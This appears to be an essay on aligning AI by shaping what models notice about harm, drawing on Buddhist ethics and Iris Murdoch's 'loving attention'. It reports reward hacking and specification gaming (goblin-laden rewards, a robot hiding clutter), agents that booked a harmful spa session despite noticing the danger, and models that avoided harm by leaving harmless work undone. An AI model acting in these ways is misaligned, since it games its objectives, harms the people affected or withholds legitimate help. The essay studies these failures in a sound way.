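# Shaping what an AI represents and finds salient about harm, as an alternative to specifying its objectives

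## What would it mean to shape what an AI notices instead of what it aims at?

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to behave as their builders and users intend. Most alignment methods shape what a system aims at. Engineers choose a goal, a score or a set of written principles and train the system towards it. A smaller line of work, some of it drawn from Buddhist ethics, tries to shape what a system notices instead. Its proponents think that if other people's suffering stood out strongly enough to a system, the system would mostly behave decently.

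The systems at issue are mostly language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. After this initial training, a model continues a text more readily than it answers a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the methods developers use to train it further into an assistant. The simplest method is to train the model to imitate examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers and pick the better one, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their picks, and developers adjust the language model so that its answers score highly with the reward model. Where a program can check an answer, as in mathematics and coding, the result of the check serves as the reward.

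Some developers add written principles. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and conduct that Anthropic wants from its Claude models, and Anthropic uses the document in training. An earlier constitution was a list of standalone principles. According to *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic dropped the list because a model that has to use judgment in unfamiliar situations needs to understand why its makers want something, and a bare instruction does not explain why.

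### The specification problem

Each of these methods needs somebody to say, in some form, what counts as good. An objective is whatever a training process or an agent works to increase or decrease, such as a reward. The specification problem is the difficulty of writing an objective that captures what its designers want in every case. In practice designers use a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want, and a system that optimises the proxy hard can score well without doing what they want. Lambert treats reward models as proxies of this kind, and traces RLHF to problems that are hard to specify. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a household robot to illustrate getting "what you asked for but not what you wanted". The robot's owner wants the house clean and everything in its place, but if the reward only penalises visible clutter, the robot can avoid the penalty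 by hiding things under tables.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a real and harmless instance. ChatGPT offered users a choice of personalities, including one called "Nerdy". OpenAI trained that personality with a reward meant to encourage a playful, nerdy style, and creature metaphors scored well on it. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI later audited, the reward tended to be higher for answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than for answers to the same problem without them. Mentions of goblins increased, and the Nerdy personality accounted for 66.7% of them while producing only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses. During training, creature words also became more common by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy instruction, although the reward applied only to samples with it.

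Models can do something similar after training, with the tasks that users give them. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes reward hacking, which exploits a flawed reward during training, from specification gaming in deployment, which exploits a flaw in how someone has set a task.

Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025), in *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, hold that in Buddhist ethical traditions good conduct comes from "skillful ways of seeing" more than from rigid rules. They propose shaping how an AI encodes its goals, beliefs and perceptions instead of prescribing what those should be. For an engineer, this means changing what a model represents and how salient each represented thing is, that is, how strongly it stands out and affects what the model does next. Words like "notice" and "see" here describe a function in the model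 and imply nothing about whether it has experiences.

### Inside a language model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, it has a list of numbers for every token, called the hidden state or activations. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) uses prompts such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", which a model may continue with "justified" or "wrong". The model produces this answer from the hidden state at the last token, so any relevant information from earlier in the sentence has to reach that hidden state. Parts of each layer called attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones. "Attention" here is an engineering term and has no special connection with moral attention.

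A representation is a pattern in these numbers that carries information about something and that later computation can use. Many representations are directions. A hidden state can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a property such as harmfulness increases along a particular direction in that space. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property off the hidden states. The common linear version computes *p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), where *h* is the hidden state, *w* and *b* are fitted on labelled examples, and σ converts the result into a probability. *UniSteer* (2026) lists truthfulness, refusal, style and sentiment among the properties that researchers have located with probes or related methods.

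Probes find only concepts that someone has labeled, but a sparse autoencoder learns without labels. It learns a large set of vectors, called features, and approximates each hidden state as a weighted sum of a few of them. Researchers work out what a feature responds to by looking at the texts that activate it.

Researchers can also change a model's representations. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 130 papers, uses honesty as an example. Researchers run the model on prompts that tell it to be honest and on prompts that tell it to lie, record the hidden states for both, and take the difference. The result is a vector *v* that points towards honesty. Activation steering adds this vector to the hidden state *h* while the model runs (*h*′ = *h* + α*v*, where α sets the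 strength), or removes the part of the hidden state that lies along it. When the steering stops, the model is as it was before. Representation training has a more lasting effect because it changes the model's weights, using a loss or reward calculated on the hidden states. For honesty, researchers train a small add-on that brings the model's hidden states closer to the honest direction.

A property that a probe reads easily at some point in a model may still have little influence there. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) reports that in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that handles several media as well as text, probes worked best at layer 27 and steering at layer 20. A high probe score therefore shows that information is present, but not that the model's behaviour depends on it.

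### Registering a harm, giving it weight, acting on it

Suppose a lender's employee asks an AI assistant to handle correspondence with a borrower who is four months behind on payments, and to agree on a repayment plan. The borrower's email is mostly about dates and amounts, but halfway through they mention that they have stopped eating, so Friday's payment should be fine.

The assistant registers the harm if its hidden states, after that sentence, carry the information that this person is in danger. A probe could test for this, and a direct question about the email could test for it more roughly. The assistant gives the harm weight if that information changes how likely it is to write one reply or another. Because this is a causal claim, testing it requires removing or strengthening the representation and seeing whether the draft changes. The assistant acts on the harm if its reply changes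 in a helpful way. For example, it might drop Friday's demand, ask whether the borrower has food in the house, and tell the employee why.

An assistant can notice the remark and still not act on it. It may give the repayment schedule more weight, or it may lean towards holding the letter back but send it anyway because the instructions require a date by the end of the day.

Research on moral competence makes similar distinctions. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) had models list the morally relevant features of a case and then, separately, divide 100 points among them by importance. Several models were worse than people at picking out the relevant features from irrelevant details. Newer models do better. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) gave eight of them 1,000 cases with and without distracting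 material. The features they named stayed much the same, with average similarity between 0.80 and 0.86, compared with 0.61 for answers about unrelated cases. The team concedes that a model reciting stock considerations would look just as stable, and that analysing a case on request does not establish competence in practice. The points a model assigns to a feature also don't measure that feature's causal weight, since a model can give the borrower's hunger 40 points out of 100 and still write the same letter.

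But nobody asks the assistant about the borrower's remark, and this matters because a narrow instruction can lead a model to leave out something important. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) gave four language models written radiology cases in which a lung nodule appeared alongside something life-threatening. When told to report every significant finding, the models mentioned the dangerous one almost every time. When told to provide a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned it in 8% of cases and the best of the four in 53%. These are older models, and one flagship model in another part of the study kept reporting the danger. Shin compares the effect to the experiment in which people counting basketball passes fail to see a person in a gorilla suit. However, Shin measured only what the models reported, so we don't know whether they failed to register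 the finding or registered it and left it out.

Studies of AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, disagree about whether agents usually fail to notice a problem or fail to act on it. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) puts six recent models in simulated workplaces where a colleague may need help that nobody has requested. In 88 of 91 failures the model never noticed the need, and when it did notice, it acted in 73 of 76 runs. How busy the simulated day was also affected whether models noticed. On five dimensions of teamwork, however, most failures came after the model had noticed the problem, and stronger models failed this way more often.

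In *SEAM*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found that second kind of failure on a large scale in agents that operate a computer. In one task, the agent has to book a spa session for a client whose record says she is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. The session's page lists the tub at 40 °C. General-purpose open-weight and flagship models took harmful actions like this in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs, depending on the model and its settings. When the user's instruction stated the danger in one sentence, the range fell to 1.1–22.0%. The agents had opened the decisive page in at least 99.3% of runs where the task led to it, and they flagged the harm when asked about the same screens. Models that reason in writing before acting often wrote down the conflict and confirmed the booking anyway. Proprietary models from Anthropic and OpenAI took harmful actions in at most 3.6% of runs,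 although three of the five configurations achieved this partly by leaving harmless work undone.

The debt case resembles the spa case because the warning is in the borrower's email, not in the employee's instruction. If the assistant never registers the remark, it needs to read more carefully. If it registers the remark and carries on, either it gives the remark too little weight or that weight doesn't affect what it does. A change of salience would have to fix this second kind of failure.

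### The debt case under a reward, a rule and a change of salience

*Everyone is unique* (2026) introduces DebtGPT, a language-model agent for debt collection trained to optimise long-term financial recovery and user experience together. A lender who trained the assistant on a similar reward would be relying on the user-experience term to protect the borrower. Suppose the lender measures user experience by a satisfaction rating. A borrower who goes without food to pay on Friday raises the recovery term, and may well give a courteous agent full marks. Training could even favour a kind word about meals because it makes people more likely to pay. DebtGPT need not behave like this, but these two measurements would not penalise an agent that did. The lender could add a term for the borrower's health, but would have to measure health from an exchange of emails, and any measure would be another proxy.

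A rule might require the AI to stop asking for money and give out a helpline number if a customer mentions a danger to health. An auditor can check compliance in an afternoon. Askell and colleagues credit rules with this kind of transparency and with being harder to manipulate, but point out that they often fail to anticipate the situation at hand. This rule has to apply to the borrower's remark but not to someone else's mention of fasting for Ramadan, and it offers a phone number to a person who needs groceries. Askell and colleagues also worry that a model trained to follow a similar rule, "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics", even where this doesn't help the person, may generalise into one that cares more about covering itself than about the person.

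Claude's constitution favors judgment, and it asks Claude to keep caring about the wellbeing of people in a conversation whom it isn't working for, without taking their side in a negotiation. The borrower is one of these people. Claude can use this judgment only if it first notices the remark, so the constitution already depends on salience, though it tries to produce it with words.

An engineer could change what is salient to the assistant directly, without specifying what it should do about Friday's payment. One way is to collect pairs of messages that differ only in whether the writer is in distress, find the direction that separates their hidden states, and strengthen it while the assistant works. Another is to train the weights so that even an offhand sign of distress produces a strong representation with wide effects on later computation. The hope is that an assistant that can already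 say what a hungry person needs will use that knowledge once it gives the hunger as much weight as the schedule. Its reply could then suit a borrower who has lost a job or one with an eating disorder, with no separate instruction for either. Getting the strength right would be hard. If the change is too weak, the letter goes out as before, and if it is too strong, the assistant may find distress in every late payment and never agree a plan with anyone.

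### The central claim and two doubts about it

Proponents claim that current models already have much of the knowledge that good conduct requires, but don't reliably act on it when nobody raises the matter. The spa bookings fit that description well, and the missed needs in the simulated workplaces fit it less well. Proponents argue that if suffering is made more salient to a model, the model will respond to it even in situations no designer foresaw, because it is responding to the suffering rather than to a list of situations. They don't have to claim that perception is enough for good conduct. An assistant that gave the borrower's hunger its full weight would still need to know which payments the lender can waive.

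Shaping what a model notices may still require specifying an objective. Somebody has to choose the messages that define distress and decide how strongly the model should respond to them, and representation training minimises a loss, which is an objective like any other.

The other doubt is that seeing suffering need not lead to caring about it. A salient fact can strongly influence what an agent does next and still push it the wrong way. A ruthless debt collector notices at once that a borrower has stopped eating, and finds the fact salient because it shows that the borrower will go hungry before missing a payment. The Buddhist account of perception is partly an attempt to explain what that collector fails to see.

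## How does Buddhist ethics make perception the thing to change?

The ruthless debt collector knows that the borrower has stopped eating. On a Buddhist account, the collector's mistake is in what they take the borrower to be. *What can we learn from Buddhist moral psychology?* (Oxford University Press, 2015) starts from the claim that "human perception is always perception-as". People see one another as friends or enemies, helpers or competitors, and get ready to act accordingly.

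Buddhist psychologists divide an act of perception into five parts: contact with an object, a hedonic tone (how pleasant or unpleasant it is), ascertainment (taking the object to be a certain kind of thing), the selection of an action, and an intention, which may form before the perceiver is aware of it. On this account, perceiving something already includes evaluating it and deciding what to do. The collector reads the email with some satisfaction, recognises a debtor who will pay, and already intends to send the demand.

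The philosopher Jay Garfield builds his reading of Buddhist ethics on this psychology. In *Seeing Sentient Beings* (2017), he calls it moral phenomenology, an ethics that mainly evaluates how people experience themselves and others, rather than their duties, their character or the results of their acts. It trains people to see better, on the assumption that better conduct will follow. Garfield admits that this relies on "two rather optimistic theses": that seeing the world rightly leads inevitably to appropriate action, and that practice can change how people see. He adds that either could be wrong.

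The collector looks like a counterexample to the first thesis. Garfield could reply that someone who sees a hungry person as a reliable payer isn't seeing rightly. That reply preserves the thesis but makes some concern for the person part of seeing rightly. An accurate list of facts about the borrower would not show that the collector had that concern.

### How the self distorts what people see

Garfield draws mainly on Śāntideva, an 8th-century monk at Nālandā University in India, and his poem, the *Bodhicaryāvatāra*. In *What is it like to be a bodhisattva?*, Garfield (2011) translates the poem's title as *How to Lead an Awakened Life*. The poem is a guide to cultivating bodhicitta, a commitment to become fully awakened for the benefit of all beings. A bodhisattva is someone who has cultivated bodhicitta.

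A confusion about the self stands in the way. Buddhists teach that a person is a changing stream of mental and bodily events with no enduring self behind it (non-self). People instinctively believe they have such a self, and they sort what they meet by how it affects that self. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics in Indian Buddhism* describes three results: attraction to whatever seems to strengthen the self, aversion to whatever seems to threaten it, and indifference to everything else. Indifference comes closest to a failure of salience. A stranger's hunger neither helps nor threatens me, so I hardly notice it. The collector's fault is attraction, because the borrower's hunger is useful.

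Learning about non-self from a book doesn't remove the distortion. Śāntideva distinguishes aspirational bodhicitta from engaged bodhicitta, and compares them to wanting to travel and having travelled. Someone at the first stage knows what kind of perception to aim for but only has it at the second. The computer-using agents showed a similar gap between knowledge and action when they booked the spa session despite being able to name the danger when asked. Buddhists use meditation to close this gap, turning what people know into what they see. Garfield concedes that it is "far from clear" to what extent this is possible.

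Garfield's modern evidence comes from research on implicit bias, the automatic association of negative traits with some groups of people. As he summarises it, people who campaign against racism show this bias as much as anyone else, and they can't detect it by introspection. This fits the claim that perception can go wrong even in people with good beliefs. It gives less support to the claim that practice can correct perception, because the effects of training fade unless people repeat it regularly. Garfield suggests that long-term meditation may work better, but he doesn't present this as an established finding.

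### Śāntideva's argument

The poem's best-known argument, in chapter 8, verses 90 to 103, starts with the equality of self and other. Other people want happiness and dislike suffering just as I do, so I should protect them as I protect myself (verse 90). We protect the body as one thing even though it has many parts, and we should treat the world's beings in the same way (91). I don't feel your pain, but you find it as hard to bear as I find mine (92–93). I should relieve it because it is suffering, like my own (94). Śāntideva then asks what is so special about me that I look after only myself (95–96).

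Priest, Garfield and Jenkins (2014), in *The Śāntideva Passage*, find gaps in the reasoning of these verses. The parts of a body look after one another because they make up a working whole, but a crowd of people doesn't obviously form one. An egoist can also answer the question of what is special with "because it is mine".

Śāntideva then attacks that answer. He argues that I guard against tomorrow's pain even though it does not hurt me now and the person who will feel it is not strictly the same as me (97–98). If I look after that person, he asks, why not others? Priest and colleagues reply that my future self stands in a special causal relation to me: if I drink too much tonight, that self gets the hangover, not my neighbour. Śāntideva also argues that a hand helps an injured foot although it doesn't share the pain (99), and that people favour themselves only because they construct a self,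 a mistake they should give up (100).

The claim that suffering has no owner comes in verses 101 to 103:

1. A person is a series and a collection of events. Like a queue or an army, it is nothing over and above its members.
2. So, strictly speaking, nobody owns any suffering.
3. Without owners, no difference between my suffering and yours could justify preventing only mine.
4. Everyone agrees that we should prevent suffering.
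5. So we should prevent all of it, and if we needn't, I have no special claim to relief either.

This argument works only if suffering is real in a way that persons aren't. Followers of the Abhidharma, an early Buddhist analysis of experience, could accept that, because they held that momentary events such as pains are ultimately real and that "person" is a convenient name for a collection of them. But Śāntideva belonged to the Madhyamaka school, which holds that nothing is ultimately real, so if that were a reason to disregard persons, it would also be a reason to disregard pain. The 15th-century Tibetan commentator rGyal tshab avoids the problem by reading the verses as a challenge to egoists to justify giving their own suffering priority, given that suffering is bad wherever it occurs. But as Priest and colleagues point out, anyone who grants that suffering is bad no matter whose it is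 has already granted the conclusion.

The passage may have more than one author. The meditation chapter has about 58 verses in the oldest known version of the poem and 186 in the standard one, and all the material on ownerless suffering appears to be a later addition. The earlier version encourages a bodhisattva to identify with other people, while the reviser treats the idea of a self as the problem.

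### Is there anyone left to care for?

Paul Williams, a scholar of Buddhism, argued in *Altruism and Reality* that the ownerless-suffering argument destroys the bodhisattva path it is supposed to support. Buddhists usually say that persons are not ultimately real but are conventionally real, meaning real enough for everyday purposes. Williams replies that people can be selfish even if persons are only conventionally real. In a passage quoted in *Does Anātman Rationally Entail Altruism?* (Harris 2011), he writes that if there is any difference between himself and another person, Archibald, "I can still be selfish". To rule that out, Williams thinks, Śāntideva must deny that persons exist even conventionally. But then a bodhisattva could not tell the person in pain from the person next to them, and would not know whom to help.

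In *The Reality of Altruism*, Siderits (2000) replies that Śāntideva can keep conventional persons if he asks what purpose the convention serves. Children have to learn to think of themselves as lasting through time. A small child who hears "You'll be sorry tomorrow" doesn't care about the person who will be sorry. Learning to care makes the child more prudent, which reduces suffering, and Siderits thinks this justifies treating a stream of events as one person. Reducing suffering also justifies caring about other people whenever we are in a position to help them. On this view, bodhisattva training completes childhood training by extending the child's concern to others. The bodhisattva still knows who is in pain, which answers Williams's worry about whom to help.

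Barbra Clayton, whose reply Harris discusses, compares the argument to arguments against discrimination. She reasons that being able to tell myself from someone else doesn't give me a reason to favour myself, and that non-self removes the obvious reason, which is that I am really identical with my future self. Wetlesen questions Williams's assumption that a conventional person has to be a separate individual in *Did Śāntideva Destroy the Bodhisattva Path?* (2002). He thinks a bodhisattva can count others as part of their own self, though Harris finds little support for this in the verses on ownerless suffering.

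Harris thinks a problem remains even if Śāntideva accepts that persons exist conventionally. If my conventional tie to my future self gives me a reason to care about its welfare, it also gives me a reason to put that self first. If the tie is too weak to do that, I may have no reason to care about anyone's future, including my own. Śāntideva answers that everyone agrees we should prevent suffering. But perhaps people agree only because they believe they and those they love will last, and someone who really accepted non-self might become apathetic instead of compassionate. Siderits can answer that suffering is bad whether or not anyone owns it, but the apathetic person has not granted this.

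Harris concludes that understanding non-self can help someone follow the bodhisattva path but does not give them a reason to choose it. Harris also suggests that the verses may be instructions for meditation. Priest and colleagues consider this reading too, and it suits moral phenomenology well. A person who meditates on these images comes to see others differently, whether or not the verses prove anything. However, this reading assumes that the new way of seeing is better. It also implies that practice cultivates compassion, and that the truth about the self is not enough to produce it.

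### If the target is consequences or character

In *Buddhist Ethics*, Garfield argues that Buddhist ethics overlaps with consequentialism and virtue ethics but is distinct from both. Other scholars disagree, and adopting their readings would change what a trainer tries to improve.

Charles Goodman reads Śāntideva as a consequentialist, for whom acts or traits are good because of what they bring about. Part of the evidence is a passage in the *Training Anthology*, another work attributed to Śāntideva, which requires a bodhisattva to work to stop all the suffering of all beings, cause a small pain where this prevents a great one, and give up a small benefit for a larger one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds it most natural to read this passage as classical utilitarianism. Garfield replies that for Śāntideva, bodhicitta aims at the good of others but does not get its value from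 it, and that trade-offs between suffering and benefit are "never on the table". He may be right about the *Bodhicaryāvatāra*, the text he is discussing, but the *Training Anthology* clearly describes trade-offs. The works attributed to Śāntideva may also have had several authors with different views.

A consequentialist trainer would want an agent to predict the effects of its actions and count everyone's welfare equally. Perceiving suffering matters because the agent can't count suffering it doesn't notice. Some versions of consequentialism put more weight on character. Goodman has defended one in which virtue is itself part of welfare, and Siderits has defended one in which the aim is to develop whatever traits make beings happier.

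Damien Keown reads Buddhist ethics as a form of virtue ethics, in which nirvana has the role that flourishing has for Aristotle. Training aims to develop stable traits that lead to an awakened life or form part of it, such as patient endurance. Someone with strong moral discipline may feel angry at an insult and hold the anger back, but someone with patient endurance doesn't become angry. This is close to Garfield's own view, because the person no longer sees the insult as an attack. Garfield objects that a bodhisattva practises for the sake of others, not for personal flourishing. The objection has limited force against Keown, who proposed his reading mainly for the Theravāda, the Buddhism of Sri Lanka and much of Southeast Asia, and reads Śāntideva's tradition, the Mahāyāna, differently.

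All three trainers might approve of the same reply to the hungry borrower, but they would examine a bad reply differently. The consequentialist would check whether the assistant misjudged how the demand would affect the borrower. The virtue ethicist would ask whether the assistant is usually considerate and why it failed to be here. Garfield would ask how the assistant perceived the remark about food.

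Javier Hidalgo combines these readings by making what a person ought to do depend on how far along the path they are. A beginner who still believes in a self has reason to build up virtues partly to reduce their own suffering. An advanced practitioner treats all suffering alike, much as a consequentialist would. Garfield's view is harder to apply when values conflict. If the assistant clearly sees both the borrower's hunger and the lender's fair claim to repayment, it still has to decide how much to ask for, and an ethics without general principles gives it little help.

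### Precepts, intention, community and practice

An account centred on perception can leave out much of what Buddhists do. Lay Buddhists commit to five precepts, against killing, stealing, sexual misconduct, lying and drunkenness, and monks and nuns take on many more rules. The Mahāyāna philosopher Asaṅga allows an advanced practitioner to break a rule out of compassion, for example by lying to save a life or, in one extreme case, by killing. In many of his examples, the practitioner must feel compassion for the wrongdoer as well as the victims. Some Theravāda texts are stricter and state that a fully liberated saint would never knowingly break a monastic rule. On either view, beginners may not set aside a precept because the right action seems obvious to them.

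Śāntideva has a rule for moments when perception can't be trusted. People who notice that they are angry, vain or partial to themselves should neither act nor speak, but "remain like a block of wood". Garfield explains this as a pause that keeps them from acting on motives they reject. The pause works only if they notice the motive. Garfield compares introspection to an optical illusion because people can be convinced that they are impartial and be wrong. He recommends asking others and taking tests for bias.

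Intention also matters separately from perception. In one story, a man gives the Buddha contaminated food that kills him. Before dying, the Buddha tells his followers not to condemn the man, who didn't know about the contamination and meant to be generous. Garfield can place intention inside perception, as the last of the five parts. Even so, the story shows that someone can mean well while misunderstanding the situation, a distinction that the phrase "seeing rightly" can obscure.

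Buddhists learn all this from other people over a long time. Śāntideva's poem probably served as a textbook in a course of study and practice, and monastic rules help monks and nuns live together and support one another's development. In a review of Garfield's *Buddhist Ethics*, Hayes (2022) describes how Buddhists teach conduct through stories, which students compare with their own circumstances, and how the right action can depend on which vows a person has taken.

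Hayes also raises a problem with practice. The Japanese Buddhist Shinran (1173–1263) spent much of his life on practices like these and found he had made no progress. He concluded that trying to become less self-centred is itself self-centred, and that liberation had to come from outside, through something like the grace of Amitābha Buddha. If Shinran was right, Garfield's second thesis fails for humans. An AI might not face this obstacle, because its developers can change it without relying on its own efforts.

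### What an engineer would have to reproduce

An engineer who borrowed this model for the debt assistant would need more than a detector for distress:

- Perception that leads to action. When the assistant represents the borrower as hungry, that representation has to count as bad and make a helpful reply more likely, as hedonic tone and intention do in the Buddhist account.
- A correction for whatever takes the place of the self. The assistant may have no fear for itself, but it could still sort everything the borrower writes by whether it helps to close the case.
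- Concern for others, added deliberately. If Harris is right, removing self-centredness could leave apathy, so it may not be enough to make a model represent itself and others alike, as self-other overlap training does.
- Knowledge that works without a prompt. The assistant should respond to the remark about food even when nobody asks it about the borrower's welfare.
- A way to stop. The assistant would need to recognise when its own state makes it unreliable and hold the letter back, and someone else would need to check, because its reports about itself could be wrong.
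- Precepts. The assistant should keep to firm rules at least until its developers have good evidence that it sees well enough to go beyond them.
- Teachers and continued practice. People would have to correct the assistant on real cases and keep testing it. A model's weights don't slip back into old habits by themselves, but later training for another purpose can change them.

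## What does Iris Murdoch's idea of loving attention add, and can it be built into a model?

The British philosopher and novelist Iris Murdoch (1919–1999) drew on Buddhist philosophy, though she called herself "a kind of Platonist". Like the Buddhists, she thought that self-centredness distorts what people see, and that much of moral life consists in correcting that distortion. Her most useful contribution for an engineer is a worked example of one person learning to see another better, including the words the first person uses before and after.

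### The mother-in-law

*The Idea of Perfection* (The Yale Review, 1964) describes a woman, M, who thinks her son has married beneath him. She finds her daughter-in-law, D, good-hearted but unpolished, too familiar, sometimes rude and always juvenile, and she dislikes D's accent and clothes. M has excellent manners and never lets this show. After a time she admits to herself that she is old-fashioned, perhaps snobbish and certainly jealous, and decides to look again. Gradually she comes to see D as refreshingly simple instead of vulgar, spontaneous instead of undignified, and delightfully youthful instead of tiresomely juvenile. M treats D exactly as before, and Murdoch suggests imagining that D has emigrated or died, to make sure that everything happens in M's mind.

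Murdoch used the example to argue against a picture of morality that she found in Stuart Hampshire and other philosophers of her time. In that picture, a person surveys neutral facts and then chooses freely, like a shopper looking over goods. Thoughts count only as preparation for public acts, so M's thoughts count for nothing because they lead to no new act. A defender of the picture could say that M has changed only in that she would now describe D differently if she spoke her mind. Murdoch replies that this could be true even if nothing had happened in M's mind in the meantime, and that M has in fact been doing something worthwhile.

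The case shows that moral work can happen without a choice, but it doesn't show that this work shapes later choices. To support that further claim, Murdoch appeals to the experience of choosing. She argues that people can choose only within the world they see, which they build up through countless small acts of looking, so by the moment of choice "most of the business of choosing is already over". If M had spent those years enjoying caricatures of D, it might never occur to her to ask D for advice. Murdoch doesn't conclude that acts matter less than vision. She also thinks that paying a bill needs no special vision, and that people may sometimes do well to follow a rule first and come to see the situation better later.

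A language model could be in M's position. It might come to represent a person differently while its replies stayed the same, and a test of its replies alone would miss the change until a later decision depended on it.

### Attention and its obstacles

Murdoch calls what M does "attention", a word she took from the French philosopher and Christian mystic Simone Weil. For Weil, attention largely means emptying oneself and waiting for a truth to appear, and its ultimate object is God. Murdoch dropped the theology and made attention more active. She defines it as "a just and loving gaze directed upon an individual reality", and uses "looking" as the neutral word.

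The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Iris Murdoch* describes three points at which attention can fail. People may not notice something that calls for attention, such as a nearby person's distress. They may notice and try to attend, but resentment or self-absorption keeps taking over. Or they may keep their mind on the other person and still not see them justly. An AI assistant could fail at the first point by not noticing that the borrower's remark about food calls for attention, and making distress more salient would mainly help with that kind of failure.

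The philosopher Lawrence Blum treats moral perception, meaning what people notice and how they interpret it, as a foundation of moral competence. He objects that Murdoch puts too much weight on private fantasy and on deliberate efforts to attend. People also absorb stereotypes of race, class and gender from their society, often without knowing it, and these affect whom they see clearly. M's snobbery, for example, works together with her jealousy. Blum's addition is especially relevant to language models because they lack M's personal reason for jealousy but learn from text that contains many people's stereotypes.

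Murdoch and Śāntideva differ over what to do about the self. Śāntideva wants people to stop believing they have one, and he extends their concern by weakening the boundary between self and other. Murdoch keeps the self but wants it quieter, which she calls unselfing, and she insists on the boundary. In her example, D is a separate person, and M has to find out what D in particular is like. In Śāntideva's poem, suffering strangers far away matter as much as anyone, but Murdoch seldom discusses them. In the debt case, a trainer who followed Śāntideva would check that the assistant took the borrower's hunger into account. One who followed Murdoch would also check whether the assistant represented this particular borrower or just a typical late payer.

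### Is the kinder view the better one?

*Depth, Articulacy, and the Ego* (Katsafanas, 2024) finds four standards for better vision in Murdoch's work. People see better when they attend closely, when they become less selfish, when they better understand the concepts they see with (conceptual articulacy), and when they love. M seems to improve on all four. She looks again, discounts her jealousy, learns to tell vulgarity from simplicity, and grows fonder of D.

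The first three standards could all serve accuracy, but love is harder to reconcile with it. New parents see their baby as uniquely precious, while an impartial observer might see a howling infant much like any other. The observer isn't wrong, but most people admire the parents' view. Similarly, Murdoch gives no reason to think impartial observers would prefer M's second view of D. She writes that M is trying "not just to see D accurately but to see her justly or lovingly". Murdoch also concedes that in real life some people might say M was deluding herself, and that she has simply imagined a case in which they would be mistaken.

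Katsafanas thinks someone can meet all four standards and still see badly. His main example is Harriet, in Murdoch's novel *The Sacred and Profane Love Machine*. She is observant, thoughtful, generous and full of love for her husband, but she hasn't noticed that he has been having an affair for nine years. When she finds out, she is tempted to call it a "scrape" and devotes herself to helping him. Other readers of Murdoch, such as Cathy Mason, hold that love reveals reality, and they could reply that Harriet's love is not the right kind. Katsafanas answers that this risks making their claim true by definition. But the novel gives Mason some support, because a friend tells Harriet that her tolerance is not true kindness and that she is "trying to spare" herself. If the friend is right, Harriet fails the test of unselfishness.

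Julius King, in *A Fairly Honourable Defeat*, shows the opposite failure, which is closer to that of the ruthless debt collector. He reads other people's vanity very accurately and uses it to hurt them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes him to show that accurate attention need not be just or loving. An assistant could therefore turn out like Julius if it aimed only at accuracy, or like Harriet if it aimed only at warmth. Katsafanas concludes that Murdoch offers ways of breaking out of bad views of people, but no recipe for a single correct view of anyone. On this reading, people tell a better view from a worse one by comparing the two.

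### Loving attention vectors

*And Then the Hammer Broke* (2024), a paper on machine ethics, contrasts Murdoch's moral vision with machine vision. Engineers improve machine vision by mapping the world with more and better data, while moral vision has to pick out which of the basic facts matter morally. In *Morality in AI*, Bombaerts, Delisse and Kaymak (2025) suggest how a language model might be made to do some of this. They have not built or tested the system, and they say their paper lacks the technical depth needed to implement it. Delisse experimented with changing a model's associations for evaluative words in a 2024 master's thesis, but *Morality in AI* gives no results from it.

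Their central idea uses embeddings, the vectors with which a model represents words. Differences between embeddings can carry meaning: the step from "king" to "queen" resembles the step from "man" to "woman". Bombaerts and colleagues propose to treat M's change of mind as a step of this kind. For each pair of words in Murdoch's example, they subtract the embedding of the dismissive word from that of the generous one:

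*v*₁ = *e*("gay") − *e*("noisy")

They do the same for "vulgar" and "refreshingly simple", "undignified" and "spontaneous", and "tiresome juvenile" and "delightfully youthful". The average of the four differences is a general loving attention vector:

*v* = (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + *v*₃ + *v*₄) / 4

Adding it to the embedding of any person X should then give, approximately, X as a loving observer would see them:

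*e*(X) + *v* ≈ *e*(X seen with loving attention)

This is the same kind of addition as activation steering, applied to the representation of a person. Bombaerts and colleagues expect a simple average to be too crude. The choice of words could also cause trouble, because Murdoch used "gay" to mean cheerful, but in recent text it mostly means homosexual, so *v*₁ would probably point partly towards sexuality. And since all four pairs describe one lively young woman, the average may include some of her liveliness as well as M's new kindness.

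They also suggest training the model with a contrastive loss, which rewards it for telling attentive readings of a person from dismissive ones. They give no formula, but a common form is

*L* = max(0, *d*(*h*, *h*⁺) − *d*(*h*, *h*⁻) + *m*)

Here *h* is the model's representation of the person, *h*⁺ and *h*⁻ are its representations of an attentive and a dismissive description, *d* measures distance, and *m* is a margin. The loss is zero when *h* is closer to *h*⁺ than to *h*⁻ by at least *m*. Another suggestion is a reward model that scores generous framings higher than dismissive ones. Probes could test whether care, fairness and dignity correspond to directions in the model.

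Other proposals change the model's attention mechanism. An attention head computes a query, a key and a value from each token. It scores one token's query against the keys of the tokens before it, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and passes on the values in those proportions. Bombaerts and colleagues would change the queries, keys and values with adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that developers can train without changing the rest of the model. They want a passage about refugees, for example, to draw in more information about vulnerability and injustice. Special tokens at the start of the text could push the model in the same direction.

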